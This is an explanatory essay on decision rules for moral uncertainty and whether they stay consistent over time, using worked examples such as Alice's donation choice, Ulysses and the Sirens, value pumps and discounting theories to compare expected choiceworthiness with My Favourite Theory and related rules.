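# Are decision rules for moral uncertainty consistent over time, and would an inconsistent agent rewrite its own values?

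## What does consistency over time mean for an agent unsure about morality?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, enough to protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but not whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

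Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting in Alice's position. These rules can be tested on a single choice like this one, but Alice will make many choices, and between them she will read, argue and change her mind. A rule that gives sensible advice on each occasion may still be inconsistent over time, for example by recommending a plan today and recommending that she drop it tomorrow. An agent that foresees this has a motive to restrict its own future choices, or to replace the rule, or the values behind it, with something more stable.

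### Credence, choiceworthiness and four rules

An agent's credence in a moral theory is the probability it assigns to the theory being true. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it under that theory. Some theories only rank options, while others also determine how much better one option is than another. Numbers can represent these differences, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

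MacAskill and colleagues think a decision rule for moral uncertainty can be right or wrong by a standard other than what the true moral theory requires. Their simplest argument uses a choice of dinner. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake for someone with her beliefs, even if animal welfare turns out to have no moral value.

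Most cases involve a trade-off. Suppose Alice has credence 0.55 in Near, a theory on which her own life and the people around her have first claim on her money, and 0.45 in Far, a theory on which strangers' needs count in full. She now has a third option, a cheap café lunch plus two nets. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last two columns will matter shortly.

| Option | Near | Far | Average at credence 0.55 / 0.45 | Average at 0.2 / 0.8 | Average at 0.9 / 0.1 |
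|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Lunch and two nets | 9 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Four nets | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 8 | 1 |

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence. Under MEC, Alice should buy lunch and two nets, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 7.2. The calculation needs an exchange rate, a number that converts one theory's units into the other's. The table's rate, one unit on Near to one unit on Far, is an assumption. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC for cases where the theories' units can be compared. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls MEC compelling apart from its need for an exchange rate. Gustafsson objects that moral theories typically don't specify how their units compare with those of other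 theories, so any particular rate seems arbitrary.

*My Favourite Theory* does not use exchange rates. The agent follows whichever theory it has most credence in, so Alice goes to the restaurant no matter how much is at stake according to Far.

A *moral parliament* gives each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does what the delegates would decide after negotiating and voting. With 55 of the 100 seats, Near's delegates could win a simple majority vote for the restaurant, so the agent's choice depends largely on the voting procedure and on what the delegates can trade.

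*Nash bargaining* treats the theories as parties to a deal. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome assumed if they reach no agreement. It then raises each theory's gain over that point to the power of the agent's credence in the theory, and picks the option for which the product of these terms is largest. If the disagreement point is zero on both theories, the restaurant and the four nets each give one theory no gain, so both options have a product of zero and Alice buys lunch and two nets.

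### Plans on a decision tree

Now give Alice some time. It is Wednesday. On Thursday she will read a new essay on duties to strangers, and on Friday she will spend the money. She thinks the essay equally likely to favour either theory. If it favours Far, her credence in Far will rise to 0.8; if it favours Near, her credence in Far will fall to 0.1. (The two figures average 0.45, her present credence. They have to, since anyone who expects an argument to move her in a particular direction on balance should have moved already.)

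A decision tree sets this out as a diagram that branches at nodes. At each node, the agent chooses, chance acts or the agent learns something. Alice's tree starts with Thursday's essay and splits into two branches, each ending in a Friday choice node with the same three options. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach while following it. "Four nets if the essay favours Far, the restaurant if it favours Near" is a plan, and so is "lunch and two nets in either case". With three options at each of two choice nodes, Alice has nine possible plans.

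A rule is time-consistent when the plan it ranks best at the start is also what it recommends at each later node. On Wednesday, MEC ranks following the essay best, with an expected choiceworthiness of half of 8 plus half of 9, which is 8.5. Splitting the money regardless comes to 7.2, and the other plans also fall short of 8.5. The last two columns of the table show that MEC still recommends following the essay on Friday, with four nets after an essay for Far and the restaurant after an essay for Near. MEC is therefore consistent in this tree, and it is consistent in general if the agent keeps its exchange rates fixed and revises its credences by the ordinary rules of probability.

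My Favourite Theory does worse in the same tree. MacAskill and colleagues allow the options under assessment to be plans as well as single acts, so we can apply the rule to plans. On Wednesday Alice's favourite theory is Near, and according to Near the best plan is to go to the restaurant, whichever theory the essay supports. If the essay supports Far, then on Friday Far is her favourite theory and the rule requires her to buy four nets instead. A defender could answer that the rule was only meant for single acts. That removes the conflict, but it leaves Alice with no guidance on Wednesday about what to do on Friday.

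### Learning, inconsistency and exploitation

Changing one's choice after learning something is harmless. Under MEC, Alice would have split the money if she had been forced to choose on Wednesday. After reading an essay in favour of Far, she may buy four nets on Friday instead. She is still following her original plan, which already covered that possibility.

A change prompted by new evidence can still be inconsistent, as the My Favourite Theory case shows. There too, Alice changes course because of the essay. But on Wednesday she had already considered what to do if the essay favoured Far, and the rule had ranked the restaurant above the nets for exactly that situation. The rule is inconsistent because it later reversed that ranking.

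An agent can also reverse a ranking when no news arrives at all. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, began the modern analysis of this problem by asking whether someone free to reconsider a spending plan would keep to it, even if everything turned out as expected. His answer was that people generally would not. Take a worker who gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. A chore on Tuesday costs 6 and brings a benefit of 10 on Wednesday. Seen from Monday, both count at half, so the chore is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and she plans to do it. On Tuesday the cost counts in full, the chore is worth −6 + 5 = −1, and she puts it off. Strotz showed that, when the weight on a date depends on how far away it is, plans survive reconsideration only if the agent discounts all future dates at one constant rate. (Halve the weight with each further day,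 and the worker would reject the chore on Monday as well as on Tuesday.)

Whether an agent can be exploited is a separate question from whether it is consistent over time. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges the academic $20 for each of three swaps: to the assistant post, to the associate post, and back to the full professorship. An agent like this, who ends up with the original offer and $60 less, is called a money pump.

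The academic's preferences are circular, but they don't change during the swaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats stable but circular preferences and preferences that reverse over time as different sources of trouble. An academic who knew all the coming offers would escape the dean's simple version by stopping after the first swap, but Gustafsson describes a version that works on someone who looks ahead. The dean first offers to settle the full professorship at once for $20. If the academic refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if the academic refuses that, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, at which they would take the assistant post. Knowing this, they would take the associate post at the offer before. Since they would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than end up with the associate post, they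 accept the first offer and pay for something that was available free.

One agent can have both defects. On Monday, someone could sell Strotz's worker a binding commitment to do the chore, then charge her on Tuesday to be released from it. Exploiting her this way requires a trader, but her plans are inconsistent over time even without one.

### Ulysses and the three kinds of chooser

Strotz's article opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses demands that his men tie him up. He must sail past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay on their island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents his problem as a tree with two choice nodes. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail untied and choose again once he hears the song. Before setting out, he prefers going home untied to going home tied, and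 prefers either to staying on the island.

A naive chooser doesn't consider that he may later depart from his plan. Naive Ulysses chooses the plan he likes best, which is to hear the song untied and then sail home, but once he hears it he stays for good. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and plans around them. Sophisticated Ulysses sees that he would stay if he were free to, so he rules out that plan and asks to be tied up.

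A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, resolute choice doesn't differ from sophisticated choice when the agent's attitudes change. The Sirens' song changes Ulysses' attitudes, so he is a poor example of a resolute chooser, even if we imagine him sailing untied and steering for home because that was his plan. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose decision rule, rather than a change in attitudes, would lead them to abandon the plan.

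Alice under My Favourite Theory is closer to that. If she is naive, she plans to go to the restaurant but then buys nets instead. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this on Wednesday and may pay for the meal in advance. If she is resolute, she pays nothing in advance and goes to the restaurant anyway, even though she has credence 0.8 that she ought to be buying nets. Whether such resoluteness is admirable or merely stubborn is much disputed.

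In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

Paying in advance is a form of binding because it removes or penalises later options. Strotz called this precommitment, and did it himself in a small way by taking his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would precommit much more if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also pay to keep options open. An agent that expects to learn more about morality has a similar reason to hesitate before binding itself. For people who can't bind themselves, Strotz proposed consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

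Rewriting goes further than binding because it changes the rule or values the agent will later use to choose. If Alice could take a pill on Wednesday that made her a lifelong follower of Near, she would not need an advance payment.

### What it could mean to fix one's values

The pill would leave Alice with fixed values, but that phrase covers at least three different agents.

A *single-theory agent* follows one moral theory whatever it later learns, whereas an agent following My Favourite Theory switches as soon as another theory becomes more credible. A *frozen-credence agent* keeps its current credences in all the theories and ignores later moral evidence. A *fixed-exchange-rate agent* still updates its credences on moral evidence, but keeps the rates at which it converts one theory's units into another's.

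Suppose Alice became one of these agents on Wednesday, and the essay she then reads favours Far. If she is a single-theory agent who follows Near, she spends her £20 at the restaurant. If she is a frozen-credence agent who uses MEC, her credences are still 0.55 in Near and 0.45 in Far, so she buys lunch and two nets. If she is a fixed-exchange-rate agent who uses MEC, her credence in Far rises to 0.8 and she buys four nets.

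The exchange rate matters as much as the credences. Suppose the essay raised Alice's credence in Far to 0.8, but she also began, for no good reason, to count one unit on Near as worth five on Far. The restaurant would then score 10, lunch and two nets 13, and four nets 8. She would accept the argument for Far but not do what her Wednesday plan prescribed for that case. Fixing the rate prevents this drift while still letting her update her credences as she learns.

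Each of the three agents would keep to its plans in Alice's tree, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone. The frozen-credence agent keeps to its plans only if it disregards the essay when planning as well as when acting. Otherwise it would rank the plan of following the essay highest on Wednesday and then not follow it on Friday. The agents differ greatly in how much they give up. Calculated using MEC on Wednesday, the expected value is 8.5 for the fixed-exchange-rate agent, 7.2 for the frozen-credence agent and 5.5 for the single-theory agent.

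Whether an inconsistent agent would rewrite its own values depends on the kind of fixing meant and the rule the agent starts from. Under My Favourite Theory, Alice has a reason on Wednesday to start following Near alone, because doing so guarantees the restaurant. Under MEC, her exchange rates are already steady, so she would only lose by making that change.

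## Is maximising expected choiceworthiness consistent over time?

MEC's consistency in Alice's tree depended on exchange rates staying steady, credences being revised by the ordinary rules of probability, and each theory's valuations staying the same over time. Under these conditions MEC is consistent in any tree, but the valuations of theories that discount the future may change.

### The proof

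For an option A, MEC calculates

EC(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · rᵢ · CWᵢ(A)

Here P(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory's own scale, and rᵢ is the exchange rate that converts that scale to a common unit. Σᵢ sums the terms over all the theories. Adding a constant to all of one theory's scores changes every option's total by the same amount, so it never changes what MEC recommends. Multiplying one theory's scores by a constant can change the recommendation, which is why the formula needs exchange rates.

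Now suppose that the agent will learn one of several things, E₁, E₂ and so on, and will then choose. A plan p picks an option p(Eₖ) for each thing the agent might learn. If theory Tᵢ is true, the plan's expected choiceworthiness is an average over these options, weighted by P(Eₖ | Tᵢ), the probability of learning Eₖ given that Tᵢ is true. Averaging again over the theories gives

EC(p) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) · Σₖ P(Eₖ | Tᵢ) · rᵢ · CWᵢ(p(Eₖ))

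The product P(Tᵢ) · P(Eₖ | Tᵢ) is the probability that Tᵢ is true and the agent learns Eₖ. So is P(Eₖ) · P(Tᵢ | Eₖ). We can therefore swap one for the other, and group the terms by what the agent learns:

EC(p) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) · [ Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | Eₖ) · rᵢ · CWᵢ(p(Eₖ)) ]

In words, a plan's expected value is the probability-weighted average of its expected values after each possible finding. Each bracket contains only the option the plan chooses after one finding. Changing the choice after E₁ does not change the other brackets, so the best plan makes every bracket as large as possible.

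Suppose the agent then learns E₁ and updates by conditionalisation. Its new credence in each theory Tᵢ is P(Tᵢ | E₁), its old credence in that theory given E₁. MEC now ranks the options by the sum in the first bracket, so it recommends the option that the best plan prescribed. In a tree with several rounds of learning and choosing, we start from the last choice nodes, replace each with the value of its best option, and repeat the argument one round earlier.

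Alice's plan of following the essay is worth 8.5 whether we group the terms by what she learns or by theory. To group them by theory, we first need the probability that the essay favours Near if Near is true, which is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. This makes the plan worth about 8.2 on Near, and the same calculation gives about 8.9 on Far. Weighting these values by 0.55 and 0.45 gives 8.5.

### What the proof assumes

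The last step relies on conditionalisation. Suppose an essay arguing for Far should raise Alice's credence in Far to 0.8, but she stubbornly stops at 0.5. MEC then scores the restaurant at 5, lunch and two nets at 7, and four nets at 5. She therefore buys lunch and two nets, although Wednesday's plan was to buy four nets.

The proof also assumes that the exchange rates are the same in the plan and at the later nodes. Only their ratio matters, since doubling all of them changes nothing. When Alice began to count one unit on Near as worth five on Far, the ratio changed and she abandoned her plan.

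Finally, each theory has to give an outcome the same score on Wednesday as on Friday. A theory can still take account of what happens in between. If Alice makes a promise on Thursday, a theory on which promises bind may rank Friday's options differently, but her plan can allow for that, because the promise is part of the branch she would then be on. The proof fails only if a theory gives the same outcome, with the same history, different scores depending on when one assesses it.

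### Case Three

Gustafsson gives an example, Case Three, in which the stakes are more even than in Alice's case. The agent starts with credence 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. The agent will then receive news that is equally likely to favour either theory, and their credence in the favoured theory will rise to 3/4. After that, the agent chooses between two options, up and down.

| News favours | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Expected value after the news |
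|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| T1 | Down | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| T2 | Down | 6 | 2 | 3 |

MEC recommends going up after either piece of news. We can also assess this plan on each theory before the news arrives. If T1 is true, the probability that the news favours T1 is 3/4 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. On T1, always going up is then worth 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, and always going down is worth 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3. By symmetry, the same holds on T2. (Imaging, a different way of supposing a theory true, leaves the probability of favourable news at 1/2, which makes always going down better than always going up.) The two remaining plans, which go up after one piece of news and down after the other, each average 3.5 across the theories. MEC therefore also ranks always going up first before the news arrives.

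The agent here satisfies plan dominance, the requirement not to follow a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory the agent has credence in. It would violate this requirement if its exchange rate between the theories changed with the news. Suppose it counts one unit on T2 as worth two on T1 after news for T1, but only half a unit after news for T2. Going down then scores 4.5 against 4.25 for going up after news for T1, and 2.25 against 2.125 after news for T2. The agent therefore goes down whichever news it gets, and this plan has an expected value of 3 on each theory, when another available plan has 4 on each.

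The agent would have been safe if it had kept to either rate. At a constant rate of two, MEC recommends going down after news that supports T1 and up after news that supports T2. This plan is worth 1.75 on T1 and 5.25 on T2. It strongly favours T2, but no other plan does better on both theories.

Gustafsson draws the same conclusion in general terms. MEC always satisfies plan dominance and separability (the requirement that a choice not depend on options the agent can no longer reach) as long as the exchange rates stay the same, even if they aren't well founded. He thinks MEC might still be our best approach, because even arbitrary rates give an agent's choices a structure that rules out these failures. He leaves open that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, in which case nobody would need exchange rates. But he says this doesn't help someone who is uncertain,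 because it doesn't tell them which theory to be certain of.

Consistency therefore doesn't settle which rate is correct. Two agents with the same credences but different fixed rates could make opposite choices all their lives and still both keep to their plans.

### Why a consistent agent doesn't avoid moral evidence

Suppose Alice could read the essay for free. Under MEC she would never pay to avoid reading it. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility expects to do at least as well if it looks at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was writing about uncertainty over facts, but if the exchange rates are fixed, the same mathematics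 applies with moral theories in place of his factual hypotheses.

The proof needs only one more step than the proof of consistency. An agent that doesn't look at the evidence has to pick one option for all the brackets, while an agent that looks first can pick the best option for each bracket. The agent that looks could still pick the same option for all of them, so looking can't lower its expected value. Looking raises the expected value unless one option is best whatever the agent learns.

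For Alice, reading the essay is worth 1.3 units, the difference between 8.5 for following it and 7.2 for her best choice without it. A weaker essay that would only move her credence in Far to 0.5 or 0.4 would be worth 0 units, because she would buy lunch and two nets in either case.

Moral evidence is often less clear than this. Alice might finish the essay only fairly confident that its main argument works. Graves extends Good's result to agents like her in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. These agents learn nothing for certain and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule. Alice would work out what her credences would be if the argument worked and what they would be if it didn't, then average the two, weighting each by how likely that case now seems.

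Philosophers disagree about how widely the result applies. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions, one of which is that looking at the evidence is not itself a loss and doesn't affect how well the options turn out. This assumption matters for moral evidence because a moral theory can count looking as wrong. Suppose that, according to Near, even weighing one's friends against strangers is disloyal, so reading the essay loses 3 units on Near. Since Alice's credence in Near is 0.55, her expected loss is 1.65, which is more than the 1.3 she would gain, so under MEC she should not read it. She isn't being inconsistent, because a theory she takes seriously counts reading the essay as a loss in itself.

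A more worrying kind of avoidance appears when the exchange rates are unstable. Suppose Alice foresees that, if the essay favours Far, reading it will also make her count one unit on Near as worth thirty on Far. She would then go to the restaurant even with credence 0.8 in Far. By Wednesday's rates, the restaurant is worth 2 if the essay favours Far and 9 if it favours Near, so reading the essay is worth only 5.5. She would do better to skip it and take the 7.2, and she would give up as much as 1.7 units to avoid reading it, because she doesn't trust how she would act on the evidence.

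### Theories that discount the future

Near and Far disagree about distance in space. Theories can also disagree about distance in time by discounting later benefits at different rates. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 means that each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by 0.9.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in an impatient theory with an annual discount factor of 0.5 and a patient theory with one of 0.9. It can secure either 10 units of benefit in year 10 or 12 units in year 11. Both theories give a unit of immediate benefit the same value. The agent restarts the discounting whenever it reconsiders, so year 10 counts in full once it arrives. The agent receives no new moral evidence in the meantime.

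| Year of assessment | 10 units in year 10 | 12 units in year 11 | MEC recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 1.748 | 1.886 | waiting |
| 7 | 4.27 | 4.31 | waiting |
| 8 | 5.30 | 5.12 | taking the 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | taking the 10 |

The agent plans to wait, but in year 8 it changes its mind without having learned anything, even though neither theory has reversed its ranking. The 10 units are always better on the impatient theory, since 12 × 0.5 is 6, and the 12 are always better on the patient theory, since 12 × 0.9 is 10.8. Only the size of the scores has changed. Restarting the discounting in year 10 multiplies the impatient theory's scores by 1,024 and the patient theory's by about 2.9, so the impatient theory now counts for about 357 times as much relative to the patient theory as it did at the start. This uneven growth has the same effect as a drifting exchange rate between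 the theories, even if the agent keeps the rate fixed.

The agent could instead carry its original weights forward. In year 10, it would still multiply the impatient theory's scores by 0.5 to the power of 10 and the patient theory's by 0.9 to the power of 10. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become about 0.003 for the impatient theory and 0.997 for the patient one. Waiting scores higher, 10.79 to 10, so the reversal disappears.

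Millner and Heal (2016) prove a version of this in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* for groups whose members discount at different rates. A group that ranks plans by a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities is time-consistent if and only if each member's weight at a later date is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the power of the number of years elapsed.

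The drawback is that the impatient theory has almost no influence after ten years, although the agent still thinks it as likely as not to be true. If offered 10 units immediately in year 10, the agent would wait a year for anything above 11.12, while someone certain of the patient theory would wait for anything above 11.11. A second agent that differed only in first facing the question in year 10 would take the 10 units over 12 units a year later.

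Millner and Heal defend the shrinking weights, in some settings, with a story about twins. On their 60th birthday, Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers enjoying the next ten years, while Bertha saves. After those ten years, a planner who weighs the twins equally at every date would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal believe most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her enjoyment.

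The defence doesn't carry over easily to moral theories. Ada has a smaller claim on the money in later life because of what she received earlier, but a theory receives nothing when an agent acts on it. The impatient theory's weight under MEC is supposed to reflect how likely it is to be true, and acting on it for ten years provides no evidence against it.

Whether the agent should carry the weights forward depends on which version of the impatient theory we consider. On one version, a benefit in year 10 is worth less than one in year 0, no matter when the two are compared. The theory's valuations then stay the same over time, so the consistency proof applies, and the weight in year 10 is rightly tiny because, according to the theory, little is at stake by then. But a defender of this version has to explain why year 0 is special. On a more natural version, we owe more to people who are closer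 to us in time, as we might owe more to friends than to strangers. Benefits in year 10 then matter fully once year 10 arrives, so the theory's valuations change over time and the proof no longer guarantees that MEC is consistent.

### Can another way of combining the theories do better?

Any two different discount factors can produce a reversal like the one in the example. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) studied groups whose members discount at different rates but otherwise value outcomes alike. They show that any weighted sum of the members' utilities is biased towards the present if at least two members with different rates have some weight. This means that the sum favours one option when the benefits are close and another when they are distant, at least for some choices. Jackson and Yariv calculate that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the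 weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). An agent with its credence spread this way would show declining impatience, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Every theory the agent considers meets Strotz's condition for plans to survive reconsideration, which is a single constant discount rate, but the weighted sum of the theories does not.

Using a single compromise discount factor would make the agent consistent, but it could also make the agent reject a change that both theories favour. For example, with a factor of 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would reject a change that adds 48 units this year, removes 140 next year and adds 100 the year after. The change is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 on the impatient theory and 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 on the patient theory, but 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 at the compromise rate.

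Jackson and Yariv prove that this is unavoidable within their framework, which uses similar streams of outcomes. They look for a collective utility function, which gives each stream a single score based on the members' preferences. If this function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent by their definition, it must use one member's discount factor. If, in addition, members with the same discount factor have the same utility function up to scale and zero point, the collective function reproduces one member's preferences, which makes that member a dictator.

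Some of the theorem's assumptions fit moral theories better than others.

| Assumption | Does it hold for moral theories? |
|---|---|
| All members face one common stream of outcomes. | Yes. The agent follows one course of action, and every theory assesses it. |
| Each member's utility is a sum over periods, discounted at a constant rate. | Only for some. It suits a utilitarian theory with discounting, but not a theory on which the value of one year depends on what happened in others. |
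| Discount factors lie strictly between 0 and 1. | Not for a theory that counts all years equally, whose factor is 1. |
| Within a period, utility rises smoothly with consumption. | Not for theories with absolute prohibitions, or for theories that only rank options. |
| At least two members have different discount factors. | It depends on the agent. If all its theories share one factor, a weighted average is consistent. |
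| The collective ranking respects unanimity. | Yes, under MEC. An option that scores higher on every theory has a higher average. |

Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires that placing the same outcome in front of two streams never changes which one ranks higher, and that periods in which two streams agree never affect the ranking. Millner and Heal object that these conditions compare rankings made at a single date. They call the first condition stationarity and distinguish it from consistency between dates, which Alice's plan has under MEC. A third property, which they call time invariance, holds if the group ranks future streams in the same way whenever it is asked. Any two of these properties imply the third. A group with mixed discount rates can't have stationarity without a dictator, so it has to give up either consistency or time invariance. Carrying the weights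 forward gives up time invariance.

Millner and Heal think that time invariance is the right property for a household to give up, but giving it up is harder to justify for an agent unsure about morality. MEC's weights are credences, which should change with evidence, not with the passage of time. If the agent also has credence in theories that discount from the present moment, whenever that is, it ranks the future in the same way each year until it learns something new. Such an agent satisfies time invariance, but its plans will not be consistent. Today the agent in the example would sacrifice up to about 0.14 units to lock in the later benefit, and in year 10 it would sacrifice up to 1.6 units to get out of the arrangement.

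## What goes wrong when theories cannot be compared on a stable scale?

*In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) defends a rule that needs no exchange rates. Gustafsson later recounted that he and Torpman had claimed immunity to value pumps as one of its advantages. A value pump is a money pump in which the agent loses moral value. The agent makes a series of choices, each of which its rule permits, and ends up with an outcome that every theory ranks below one the agent could have kept without giving anything up.

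Doing without exchange rates is attractive because a rate can be hard to find even between closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so we could try to set a rate by equating the value of saving one such person on each theory. But the rate then depends on the person's age. Suppose a drug gives a patient nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length in years. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 units on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, a rate of nine to one. For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism, a rate of about 16.5 to one.

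### A pump for the option most likely to be right

*My Favourite Option* also avoids exchange rates between theories. Under this rule, the agent picks the option most likely to be right, judged by the total credence of the theories that favour it.

The rule is appealing when an agent's credence is split among many theories. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in prioritarianism, split evenly among thirty versions that differ over how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Each version has 0.03, and utilitarianism has the remaining 0.1. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should follow utilitarianism, even when another option is best according to all thirty versions. MacAskill has used a similar example against My Favourite Theory.

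But My Favourite Option is vulnerable to a money pump. For example, an agent might have pledged £100 to a hospice and have some credence in each of three moral theories (the numbers are invented).

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.4 | hospice, school, forest |
| T2 | 0.3 | school, forest, hospice |
| T3 | 0.3 | forest, hospice, school |

A broker offers to move the pledge from the hospice to the forest for £1, a fee too small to change any theory's ranking. T2 and T3 both favour the forest, so the move has a 0.6 chance of being right and the agent accepts. For another £1 each time, the broker then offers to move the pledge to the school, which T1 and T2 favour over the forest, and then back to the hospice, which T1 and T3 favour over the school. Each move has a 0.7 chance of being right, so the agent accepts both. The hospice ends up with £97 instead of £100, which is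 worse on all three theories. An agent following My Favourite Theory would have followed T1 and refused the first offer.

Gustafsson uses the pump to answer the complaint about divided credence. If the complaint assumes that the agent should do what is probably right, it relies on a rule that is vulnerable to the pump. If it assumes that the thirty versions are really one theory, there must be a principled way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

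MacAskill and colleagues doubt that value pumps show much, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply that an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss by regulating its own behaviour. Gustafsson thinks a very modest amount of backward reasoning is enough to defeat that reply. Either way, My Favourite Theory does well here because the agent's credences, and therefore its favourite theory, stay the same throughout the pump.

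### Case Two

Alice's favourite theory changed, and under My Favourite Theory she abandoned her Wednesday plan. But she chose four nets after an essay for Far and the restaurant after an essay for Near, just as she would have under MEC, so her inconsistency did no obvious damage. In 2022 Gustafsson argued against My Favourite Theory, which he had previously defended, using an example in which following the favourite theory at each step is worse according to every theory.

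He starts from a familiar objection to My Favourite Theory. In Case One, an agent has slightly more credence in T1 than in T2. Going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while going down is worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent should go up. Critics object that this risks losing three units on T2 to gain one on T1, but a defender can reply that without an exchange rate between the theories, three of T2's units can't be called more than one of T1's.

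That reply is not available in Case Two. The agent begins with credence 1/2 in each theory and expects a new argument that is equally likely to support either one. Suppose the argument will raise the agent's credence in the theory it supports to 0.6.

| Argument favours | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (node a) | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 (node a) | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 (node b) | Up | 1 | 5 |
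| T2 (node b) | Down | 4 | 4 |

At node a the favourite is T1, which ranks 5 above 4, so the agent goes up. At node b the favourite is T2, and the agent also goes up. My Favourite Theory therefore leads the agent to follow the plan of going up in either case.

If T1 is true, the argument favours T1 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. On T1, going up in either case is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and going down in either case is worth 4. The figures are the same for T2.

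| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up at both nodes | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Down at both nodes | 4 | 4 |
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The agent loses on average whichever theory is true. Going up instead of down gains one unit when the true theory is the favourite and loses three when it isn't. The true theory is the favourite only six times in ten, so the average loss is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 of a unit. If the argument shifts credence by a quarter or more, the true theory is the favourite often enough for the gains to make up for the losses.

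The calculation doesn't require comparing a unit on T1 with a unit on T2. If we multiplied every number in the T2 column by a million, going down at both nodes would still score higher than going up at both nodes in each column. The agent's moral uncertainty therefore doesn't justify going up at both nodes, because the agent knows that going down at both is better whichever column is right.

The agent violates plan dominance by going up at both nodes. My Favourite Theory still satisfies separability, the requirement to disregard options that are out of reach, because its choice at node a depends only on T1's evaluation of the two options still open.

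Plan dominance requires more than following the theories at each choice where they all agree. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a formal study of rules whose credences shift with the context of a decision, defines a weak Pareto principle: if an action scores lower than another on every theory, it must also rank lower overall, whatever the context. My Favourite Theory meets that condition at both nodes of Case Two, where the theories disagree about the actions and agree only about the plans.

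At the start, neither theory would recommend the plan the agent will follow. T1 favours going up only at node a, and T2 favours going up only at node b. An agent could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to go down and then doing so, but it would have to disregard the argument it had just learned.

### Rules that rescale the theories

One possible reason My Favourite Theory fails is that it uses only one theory at a time. Several other rules use all the theories without assuming we know how the theories' units really compare.

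The *Borda rule*, which comes from voting theory, uses only rankings. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of available options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another.

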